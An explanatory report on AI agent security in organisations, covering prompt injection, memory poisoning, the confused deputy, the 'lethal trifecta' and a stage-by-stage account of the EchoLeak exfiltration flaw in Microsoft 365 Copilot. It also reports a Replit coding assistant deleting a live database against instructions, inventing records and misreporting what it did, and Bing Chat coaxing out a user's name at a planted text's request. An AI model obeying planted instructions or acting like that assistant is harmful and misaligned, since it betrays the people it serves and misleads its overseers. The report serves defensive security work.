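# Security risks of AI agents in organisations: prompt injection, data leaks between agents, and shadow AI

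## AI agents, networks of agents and the security terms used here

A language model produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to other software so that it can also take actions. Organisations give agents access to mailboxes, files and databases, where they work with the permissions of the people they serve. This creates three linked security risks. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an agent will read it in order to redirect the agent's work. Agents can also leak private data to the wrong party when they pass work to one another. Finally, employees can use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which is known as shadow AI.

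### How an agent works

A language model produces each output using only what it learned in training and its context window, which is the single stream of text it reads beforehand. It keeps nothing from one output to the next unless other software puts the earlier text back into the stream.

To make an agent, developers add tools and a harness. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching mail, querying a database or sending a message. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and turns the outcomes of those actions back into text for the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, describe the result as a loop: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, observe the outcome, repeat. (By "plan" they mean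 output that one would associate with planning if a person had produced it. They make no claim about human-like thought.)

Suppose a furniture maker runs an office assistant of this kind in its accounts department. The assistant has one tool that reads the department's mailbox, one that looks up company records such as invoices, orders and the staff calendar, and one that sends email. A clerk asks it to answer the morning's supplier emails. The context window then holds the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the clerk's request.

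The model first outputs a short plan and a call to the mail tool. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it produces text that names the tool and the search terms, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the context window. The search finds one email, from a timber merchant asking when the company will pay invoice 2217. The model reads the whole context window again, now including the email, and calls the records tool with the invoice number. The record shows that the invoice is approved and payment is due on Friday. On the third pass, the model calls the send tool with a two-line reply to the merchant. On the fourth, there is nothing left to answer, so the model writes the clerk a summary and the loop stops.

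Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. If the merchant had complained about a late delivery, the model would have looked up an order instead of an invoice. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the steps, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in code and the model fills in the text at each one. This freedom makes an agent harder to secure. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, points out that no one can list in advance the documents that such an agent will access.

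Usage is looser than this suggests. The programmer Simon Willison prefers to define an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Reid and colleagues also require a loop. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, uses the term more broadly and places even a simple chatbot at the rigid end of its scale. This report uses the narrower sense, in which a system without a loop is not an agent.

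The survey's scale is still useful. Kim and colleagues rate designs on seven dimensions: how much an agent relies on outside data, how sensitive the data it can access are, who sets its sequence of steps, what it can do, what it remembers, which tools it can use and how people interact with it. The furniture maker's assistant scores high on several. Anyone with its address can send it text, it can access payment records and colleagues' absences, and its model chooses the steps. It can also send mail, which the survey classes as an execution tool because it changes something in the world. Its other two tools are retrieval tools, which only collect information. However, it has only these three tools, all known to the company, and no memory that lasts beyond a session. Kim and colleagues argue that more flexible agents are less secure, because each added freedom gives an attacker another place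 to start. They base this on their reading of the literature and do not measure how much security is lost.

Developers can limit some of this freedom by capping the number of passes through the loop or having the harness pause for a person's approval before certain actions. These pauses are not always on by default. In the documentation for its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, Microsoft warns that by default an agent calls all its tools without asking the user, and advises developers to require approval for actions such as sending messages or deleting data.

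### How agents connect

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. They may do so through a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that one agent writes and another reads. Two running copies of the same assistant count as two agents, since each has its own context window. A firm may therefore have fifty agents but no multi-agent system, if none of them can affect another. It may also have a multi-agent system that nobody planned, for example when two employees' assistants edit the same calendar.

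A simple arrangement is a hub with spokes. The hub is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, gives the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for jobs whose parts can't be listed in advance, such as changing a program when it isn't known how many files must change. If the furniture maker wanted a review of its terms with forty suppliers, an orchestrator could start one worker per supplier and merge their findings. The workers don't need to communicate with each other because everything passes through the orchestrator.

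In a chain of hand-offs, one agent reads an incoming query and passes it to a specialist, which finishes the job or passes it on. Reid and colleagues found this arrangement in customer-facing services, where agents often work one at a time and pass on the full original context. This leaves little room for misunderstanding, but it also gives the last agent all the information the first one had, whether or not its part of the job requires it.

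The last shape is a web without a centre, in which agents with different owners meet on shared infrastructure. Suppose the timber merchant buys an agent too. The merchant's agent writes the email about invoice 2217, the furniture maker's assistant answers it, and the merchant's agent reads the answer. Here the shared infrastructure is ordinary email; elsewhere it might be an online marketplace. Neither firm set out to build a multi-agent system, and each controls only its own half. Reid and colleagues caution that a company can easily believe it governs every agent in a system designed for human counterparties when a supplier or customer has put an agent at the other end. What the company can do depends on where the link runs. It has full control over internal links, a contract may cover links to a partner, and a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no rules.

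In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and concluded that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. Their sample was small and they call the picture a snapshot, so the findings are weak evidence of how common planned networks are now, and weaker evidence of how common accidental ones are.

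### Five terms from computer security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a glossary of official definitions. Confidentiality, in NIST's *information security* entry, means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". The office assistant respects it if the timber merchant learns when its own invoice falls due and does not learn what a rival merchant charges. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction: the bank account on file for the merchant stays as it is until someone with the authority to change it does so. (NIST adds availability, the assurance that people can get at information when they need it, which matters less for the risks discussed here.)

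Least privilege is the rule that each person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents well. Under this rule, the office assistant would have access only to the accounts mailbox and could read payment records but not edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts treat breaches of this rule as a key concern. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, ASD's ACSC (2026) gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permission.

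The agencies also describe a hypothetical case in which a company, for convenience, gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments without attacking those systems directly, and the logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. The rule is hard to apply to agents because an agent's needs depend on what the next email asks, whereas a payroll program needs the same records every month. Whoever sets the agent's permissions is therefore tempted to grant broad access.

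A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not trust each other fully. In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, Shostack reports that some students got stuck on the meaning of "trust", so the new edition of his textbook on threat modelling uses "boundaries" instead. He observes that engineers use the word for three things at once: a place, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces it. In the office assistant, one boundary lies where the merchant's email enters the context window. Another lies between the model and the send tool, even though both belong to the same assistant. Microsoft tells developers to treat the model's output as untrusted, including the details it supplies when it calls a tool, just as they would treat text a stranger types into a web form. Its guidance gives the highest trust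 only to the developer's own standing instructions.

OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025) borrows NIST's wording to define exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". This means moving private data to someone who has no right to it. The office assistant needs no special tool for this, because the tool that sends the merchant a payment date could also send a rival's price list.

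### Contextual integrity

An agent can act within its permissions and still send an inappropriate message. The assistant is allowed to read the staff calendar and to email suppliers, but neither permission specifies which calendar entries it may include in which email. To address this question, many researchers on agents and privacy use contextual integrity, a theory that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum developed before such agents existed.

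Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, such as medicine, schooling or office life. She rejects the ideas that privacy means secrecy and that less sharing is always better. A tenant who gives a landlord financial details, for example, loses no privacy, because sharing them is a normal part of renting. Five parameters describe a flow. The sender passes the information on, the receiver (Nissenbaum's "recipient") gets it, and the subject is the person it concerns. The information type is the kind of fact shared, and the transmission principle is the condition under which it moves, such as consent, confidence, legal duty or sale.

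For example, the timber merchant emails to say that a buyer at the furniture maker has not replied for a week, and asks whom to contact instead. The assistant checks the staff calendar and answers that the buyer is away until the 14th and that a colleague is handling orders. Few people would object to that reply, but changing any one of the five values can make it objectionable.

| Parameter | In this email | A change that would make the flow improper |
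|---|---|---|
| Sender | The furniture maker, through its assistant | The buyer's doctor |
| Receiver | The merchant's sales clerk | A debt collector looking for the buyer |
| Subject | The buyer | The buyer's daughter, whose dates away are in the same calendar |
| Information type | Dates of absence | The medical reason for the absence |
| Transmission principle | The company shares what an order requires | The buyer gave the dates to the personnel office in confidence |

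Nissenbaum insists that an analyst specify all five parameters, because a description that omits one is ambiguous. She cites two large survey experiments in which every parameter affected people's judgements of privacy. Her own example is a video camera in a public street. The camera changes the transmission principle because the people it films can see a passer-by but not the camera's operator. This is true even if the information is unchanged because, as the camera's defenders argue, any passer-by could see the same people.

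*PrivacyFlow* (2026), a paper on privacy in AI agents, lists three ways in which an agent's message typically goes wrong. An assistant replying about the buyer's absence could make each mistake. The reply may contain the protected fact or needless detail ("recovering from back surgery"). It may go to too wide an audience, such as everyone copied into a long thread. Or it may omit the fact but still allow someone to infer it. For example, if the assistant writes that the buyer will work half days for six weeks, a merchant who has heard about the bad back can infer the surgery. A filter that scans outgoing mail for medical words would probably catch the first mistake but miss the third.

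The theory has gaps, some of which Nissenbaum concedes. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has argued for a sixth parameter, use, and she is increasingly persuaded. Use matters for an agent because it could consult the buyer's absences either to redirect an order or to compile a report on attendance. The report might trouble the buyer even if it went to a manager who already had the dates. Another gap is that some of what agents do has no settled norms. The theory begins with a presumption in favour of established norms, but Nissenbaum allows an analyst to judge a practice without precedent by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context, although reasonable people will sometimes reach different answers.

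*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the five parameters from disclosures to actions. It treats an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever or whatever it affects. The information type then includes the action itself, and the transmission principle becomes the authority the user has delegated. If the merchant had asked for the buyer's whole diary, the clerk's instruction to answer supplier emails would have covered a reply, but hardly one that handed over the diary. The sender is the hardest parameter to identify, because a request in the context window may have come from the user, an outsider, another agent or a downloaded file, and the text does not always show which.

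### Where the three risks meet

An outsider's email enters the same context window as the company's instructions, so it can influence the assistant's actions as well as its replies. In a network of agents, that influence can spread because one agent's output is another's input. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical case in which an agent picks a malicious tool, the tool feeds harmful instructions back into the system, and these compromise a second agent that trusts messages from the first, which leads to a leak of sensitive documents. Agents also pass private data to each other when no attacker is present, because they share context to get work done.

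Organisations can apply least privilege, approval steps and boundary checks to an agent only if somebody knows it exists. Reid and colleagues observe that people who use consumer agents can approve that use themselves, with no risk or compliance department to slow them down. If the clerk at the furniture maker connects a personal agent to the accounts mailbox, the timber merchant's emails will reach two agents, and the company will have set limits on only one.

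## What prompt injection is, and what it is not

In a prompt injection, someone without authority over an agent writes text that makes it act against the wishes of the person it serves. Suppose the timber merchant's email about invoice 2217 also contains an instruction for the furniture maker's assistant to attach a rival merchant's prices. If the assistant replies with the payment date and the price list, the merchant has hijacked it. The merchant needed no password, because the assistant read the email at the clerk's request and sent the prices using permissions the company had given it.

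### How the problem got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after Goodside warned it that the text might contain tricks. A day after Goodside published these examples, Willison argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that they revealed a security flaw, and proposed the name "prompt injection". Developers were already building software that joined their own instructions to text typed by strangers, who could use that text to override the instructions.

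That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People soon got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president. The next day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat the older attacks on websites but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

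In these early cases the attacker typed straight into the program, which NIST (2025) calls direct prompt injection. The attacker is the program's main user and adds instructions to the more trusted ones that the program's designer wrote. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead alters material, such as a document or web page, that the program will fetch while someone else is using it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, asking "what if it is not the user prompting?" Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user writing the prompts. By early 2023, however, Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, was reading web pages for its users. The researchers placed text in the comments of a page's code, which a browser does not display but the chatbot could read. They also built mock applications with tools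 to run searches, read and send email, and keep notes.

In one test, the planted text directed Bing Chat to get the user's real name but included no instructions on how to do it. The chatbot answered a question about the weather, asked the user about work, and then asked whether the user, who had claimed to be a journalist, wrote under a pen name. Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat accepted some prompts from a web page that it would have blocked if the user had typed them.

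An attacker could place text on a web page for a search to find, email it to a mailbox that a model reads, or trick a user into pasting it. These attacks were demonstrated on prepared examples, which showed that they were possible, but not how often they would work. An attack on a code-completion tool worked much less well inside larger programs.

### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The office assistant's context window is one sequence of tokens, in which the merchant's email comes after the company's instructions and the clerk's request. The model computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end and repeats.

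The model has no separate channel for instructions. Developers train it to follow instructions because that makes it useful, and a sentence phrased as an instruction can influence the output wherever it appears in the input. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the whole problem of prompt injection to the fact that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

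Harnesses put special markers around each block of text to show the model whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers then train models to give tool results less authority. An outsider cannot normally forge these markers. But the marker around the merchant's email shows only that the text came from the mail tool. It does not prove who wrote the email or what that person is allowed to ask for.

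Models also give the markers less weight than their designers intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state and estimate which source the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different markers, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested one on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as coming from the user. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

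This was a case study of one small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and linked it to successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but a separate test gives good evidence that style itself contributes to an attack's success, at least in the models they attacked, which included the GPT-5 family. When they reworded planted text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping its argument but removing the imitation, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

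### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to a database. A badly written program builds a command by pasting in text a visitor typed, such as a username. An attacker can type characters that end the username early and begin a new command, which the database then runs.

The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately. Because SQL has a formal grammar, the database can fix the structure of the command without the username. It treats whatever fills the blank as a value, so no choice of characters can turn that value into a command.

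In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model that worked the same way, with separate inputs for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered a model with two such inputs, but text in the data input could still hijack it. By April 2023 he thought the idea would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement given how language models were designed at the time.

On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He accepts that the two attacks look alike. In his example, a recruiter's program asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. But he calls the comparison dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection may expect a similar remedy. A database handles commands and data differently,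 whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some text as data, train models to favour the developer's instructions or scan for attacks, but in his view all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The office assistant fits this description because it can open the company's price records and the merchant cannot. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary code. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may not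 be suitable for the job.

He bases this on how models work, not on an experiment, and says only that there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will come. Ye and colleagues' findings complicate his account slightly, because the models they probed did represent who was speaking but judged it by the wrong cues. Better training might correct some of that, but it would only make the right response more likely, whereas a parameterised query guarantees it.

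David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection as companies build language models into most of their software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to bring in safer defaults.

### Jailbreaking, ordinary error and phishing

In jailbreaking, a user tries to get round the safety rules a model's maker built into it, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In March 2024 Willison complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. He uses that term only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces.

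Jailbreaking and prompt injection are better distinguished by whose wishes the attack defeats than by who the attacker is. A jailbreak defeats the wishes of the model's maker, while a prompt injection defeats those of the person or company the agent serves. The attacker is an outsider in indirect prompt injection, but in the direct form it can be the user, as in jailbreaking. The people who hijacked the remote-work bot were its users, and their victim was the startup that ran it. One attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. NIST gives the example of injected text that overrides a developer's instructions to produce forbidden output.

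Official definitions have not always distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, uses an even broader definition. According to SC Media, it includes any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. A count of "prompt injections" based on that definition may therefore include many jailbreaks, which provide little evidence of whether a stranger's email can redirect an office assistant.

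Ordinary model error involves no attacker, as when the assistant looks up invoice 2271 instead of 2217 and gives the merchant the wrong date. The distinction is less clear when a model follows an instruction that the writer never intended for it. Willison calls one such case "accidental prompt injection"; it involved a program that retrieved passages from the documentation for his own software. Attackers can also exploit errors. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who find names of software packages that models often invent unprompted, then publish malicious packages under those names.

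Phishing deceives a person, usually with a message that appears to come from someone they trust. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as the equivalent for conversational AI, in which a third party misleads the model. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading, arguing that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the developer must fix. On this view, OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users.

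The objection is convincing for crude attacks. A human clerk who found a line in a supplier's email addressed to "the assistant" would not mistake it for an order from the manager. The objection is weaker for the attacks that OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes, which increasingly resemble confidence tricks. In one example that outside researchers reported, an email about staffing changes claimed that the assistant already had authority to pass on an employee's details. The email worked half the time in testing, and a similar message might well fool a busy person. The comparison with people also doesn't have to excuse the developer. OpenAI uses it to argue for limiting what an agent can do, just as a shop limits the refunds a support worker can give because some customers will lie.

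### Four hard cases

Anthropic defines prompt injections as "adversarial instructions hidden within the content that AI models process". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian summarise the prevailing view as "instructions hidden in data", and reject it. The word "hidden" is the easiest to drop. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injections by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, treats visibility as a separate property because text in plain view on a web page can also hijack an agent. The words "instructions" and "data" raise harder problems.

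**A web page with an instruction the user wants followed.** Suppose the furniture maker gives its assistant a tool for reading web pages. The clerk asks it to open an account with a varnish supplier by following the steps on the supplier's site, and one step is to email the company's tax number to the sales desk. The clerk wants the assistant to follow this instruction, even though it comes from fetched content. If the clerk had asked only for the price of a tin of varnish, the assistant should have ignored the same instruction.

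"Instructions hidden in data" is therefore too broad a definition, because following instructions in data is often the job. Chang and colleagues conclude that nobody can classify an injection by its wording alone, and they also consider the user's task and the system's policies. The first rule in *AgentWatcher* (2026), a detector that works from written rules, covers instructions in untrusted content that add tasks departing from what the user intended. The clerk's permission likewise extends only as far as the task, so it covers the tax number but not a list of customers, even if the page asks for one.

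A false statement can deceive an agent without containing an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that statement is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would be safe from this lie but would also ignore genuine approvals.

To test detectors on this problem, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, and in the other it made a neutral request, such as saying that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta, which saw only the emails, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low scores reflect missing information more than a fault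 in the detectors, because whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user has authorised, and the emails don't show that.

In the same experiment, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that falsely claimed authority, even though the user had asked only for a summary. The false claim added only about four percentage points, which suggests that it was not the main problem.

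Researchers disagree about whether false information supplied by an attacker counts as prompt injection. Kim and colleagues put it in a separate category, malicious data injection, which includes false values that an attacker supplies for a payment. A definition based on authority and effect counts it as prompt injection whenever it makes the agent act against the user's wishes. That definition overlaps with plain fraud, but it covers the attacks that OpenAI reports as the most effective. The difference matters to defenders because separating instructions from data does not check whether a statement is true.

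**An agent can read a poisoned memory entry weeks after it was saved.** Suppose the company's assistant can now keep notes between sessions. In March, a line in a merchant's email leads it to save a note that a copy of every payment summary should go to a certain outside address. In April, the clerk asks for a payment summary, and the assistant reads its notes and sends a copy to that address. By then the email is gone, and the instruction comes from the assistant's own records.

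Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in 2023 in one of their mock applications. Planted text led the model to store part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and the attack resumed. Chang and colleagues cite a memory-poisoning attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, as a reason why checks on incoming content are not enough. A defence may stop an untrusted email from triggering an action today but still let it write a rule to memory that the system later treats as trusted guidance, even though the email's author has gained no authority. To catch this, the system would have to record where each note came from and keep that record attached to the note.

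**Text from a colleague with partial authority.** The furniture maker's workshop manager may change orders but has no say over payments. She adds a line to a shared order file asking the assistant to tell the varnish supplier that its money will arrive tomorrow. When the clerk later asks the assistant to answer the supplier's questions about the order, it tells the supplier that the money will arrive tomorrow. The line was in plain view, and the manager may have meant well.

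A rule that trusts insiders and distrusts outsiders would let through an unauthorised instruction in a colleague's email. Chang and colleagues note that a company's policy may count such an email as trusted content, but that this doesn't authorise every instruction in it. The user's task and the policy still set the limits. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise describes the underlying failure as one of authority, in which a system can no longer determine which instructions it should follow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reach a similar view by treating prompt injection as a breach of the norms of a context.

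All three accounts depend on someone having decided who may ask for what. The manager has authority over the order, and a promise about payment is close enough to it that she and the clerk might honestly disagree about whether she may make one. If the company has no policy on who may promise payment dates, nobody can tell from her note whether it hijacked the assistant.

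## When a hijacked agent can steal data or do damage

A hijacked agent can only do what its tools and permissions allow. If an attacker hijacks a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, the worst result is probably a wrong or embarrassing answer. An attacker who hijacks the furniture maker's assistant can reach the company's price records and outgoing mail. The impact of planted text grows with the privileges of the system that reads it, according to *Fooling AI Agents*, a study of such text on the web by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

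### The confused deputy

David C applies the term "confused deputy" to language models because outsiders can trick them into using their privileges. The term comes from an older essay, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the bills.

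Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy also found problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to the system directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to put it there. It could reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep the list of forbidden names up to date.

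The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission. An agent can become unsafe in a similar way. A tool that emails payment dates to suppliers looks harmless until the company extends the records tool to cover every supplier's prices, and a review of either tool alone would miss the problem.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and typing the billing file's name would have no effect. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, recommends capabilities for AI agents too. They suit tasks whose needs are known at the start, such as checking invoice 2217, but open-ended requests cause the same problem for capabilities as for least privilege.

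The idea of a confused deputy covers more than prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker did not need to plant text for the model, because the extension triggered a task that Anthropic had supplied. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

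An agent can also misuse its authority with no attacker present. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. Nobody had tricked it, so it was not a confused deputy. A June 2026 OWASP report on agent security, covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, includes the case because an attacker would exploit the same permissions. Removing the assistant's permission to delete live data would have prevented the accident and would also block the attack.

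### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. The attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent send the private data out. The furniture maker's assistant has all three properties because it can read company records, reads emails from suppliers and can send messages.

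Outside communication is the hardest of these to rule out, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even show the user a link to click. One tool can also supply all three properties. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It could read public problem reports that strangers can file, open private code, and publish changes containing some of that code.

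Other harms need fewer of the three properties, though some need a permission that isn't part of the trifecta. The cases below are hypothetical versions of the furniture maker's assistant, with various tools added or removed.

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A merchant obtains a rival's prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
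| Customers receive a false invoice from the company's address | No | Yes | Yes | Customers who trust the address |
| The assistant buys something the clerk did not want | No | Yes | Yes | Authority to spend |
| Salaries end up in a folder that all staff can open | Yes | Yes | No | Permission to write to the folder |
| The assistant deletes the order database | No | Yes | No | Permission to delete |
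| The clerk acts on a false payment date | No | Yes | No | A clerk who relies on the answer |
| A price list goes to the wrong merchant by mistake | Yes | No | Yes | An ordinary error, with no attacker |

An agent with no private data can therefore still do damage. OWASP (2025) keeps a separate category, tool misuse, for agents that turn legitimate tools to destructive ends, and gives Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as the example. None of this refutes Willison, whose claim concerned the theft of data. It does mean that a company which checks an agent only against the trifecta could approve one that is able to empty its order database. (Meta has since adapted the three properties into a limit for unsupervised agents, the Rule of Two.)

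### Why the outcome is hard to predict

An agent's permissions limit what an attacker could do with it, but whether a given attack reaches that limit depends partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same email can therefore hijack an agent on one run and fail on the next.

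Attackers can make up for this by trying repeatedly. Unit 42 found a scam page that contained 24 separate injection attempts. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of working, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because a model or filter that resists one attempt may well resist similar ones. Even so, a low success rate per attempt is only limited protection for a company that receives thousands of emails a day.

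Whether an injected instruction works also depends on the surrounding text, as it did in Greshake and colleagues' attack on a code-completion tool. An instruction telling the office assistant to attach a price list might work when the clerk has asked about prices but not when the clerk has asked about holidays. The email containing the instruction might also sit in the mailbox for weeks before a request leads the assistant to retrieve it.

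The third difficulty is that the agent chooses its own steps, as Bing Chat did when it coaxed out a user's name. An attacker doesn't need to know what the furniture maker calls its records tool, because the model can find it from the description in its context window. But the attacker can't be sure that the model will find the tool or use it correctly. The company can't be sure what the model will do either, because it can test its assistant on a thousand hostile emails and still not see the sequence of actions that the next one sets off.

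This unreliability has probably given companies some protection so far. In an April 2026 report on planted web text, Google noted that AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even after an attacker had compromised them, which made the attacks less worthwhile. Google expects this to change as the systems become more capable.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files, and can read whatever the employee can. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack in stages, each of which got past a safeguard or relied on a permission.

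| Stage | Safeguard | Permission that made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider emails an employee. The planted text reads like a business request to a person. | A classifier checked for prompt injection and missed it. | Anyone can write to the mailbox. |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. | Nothing kept outside mail apart from internal documents. | Copilot can read all the employee's mail and files. |
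| The model writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. | A filter removed outside links but missed a less common way of writing them. | The model can put links and images in its answers. |
| The employee's app treats the address as an image and tries to load it. | The app would load images only from approved sites. | The app can fetch images without asking. |
| A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetches the attacker's address, which contains the data. | The list did not consider what an approved service might fetch. | The service can request outside addresses for others. |

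The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee only had to use Copilot for normal work. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Copilot could not send email on its own, but the app that displayed its answers supplied the outside communication in Willison's trifecta. A company that looked only for a send tool would have missed this. The attack also involved two confused deputies. The model used the employee's right to read files on behalf of a stranger. The Teams service, the kind of ordinary program Hardy described, used its place on the approved list to fetch an address for someone who was not on the list.

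Removing any one of these permissions would have stopped this theft. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content. This fits Willison's observation, across many products, that vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. That works against theft, but a planted email might still distort the answer an employee receives.

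Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are based on what the flaw would have allowed. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against customers.

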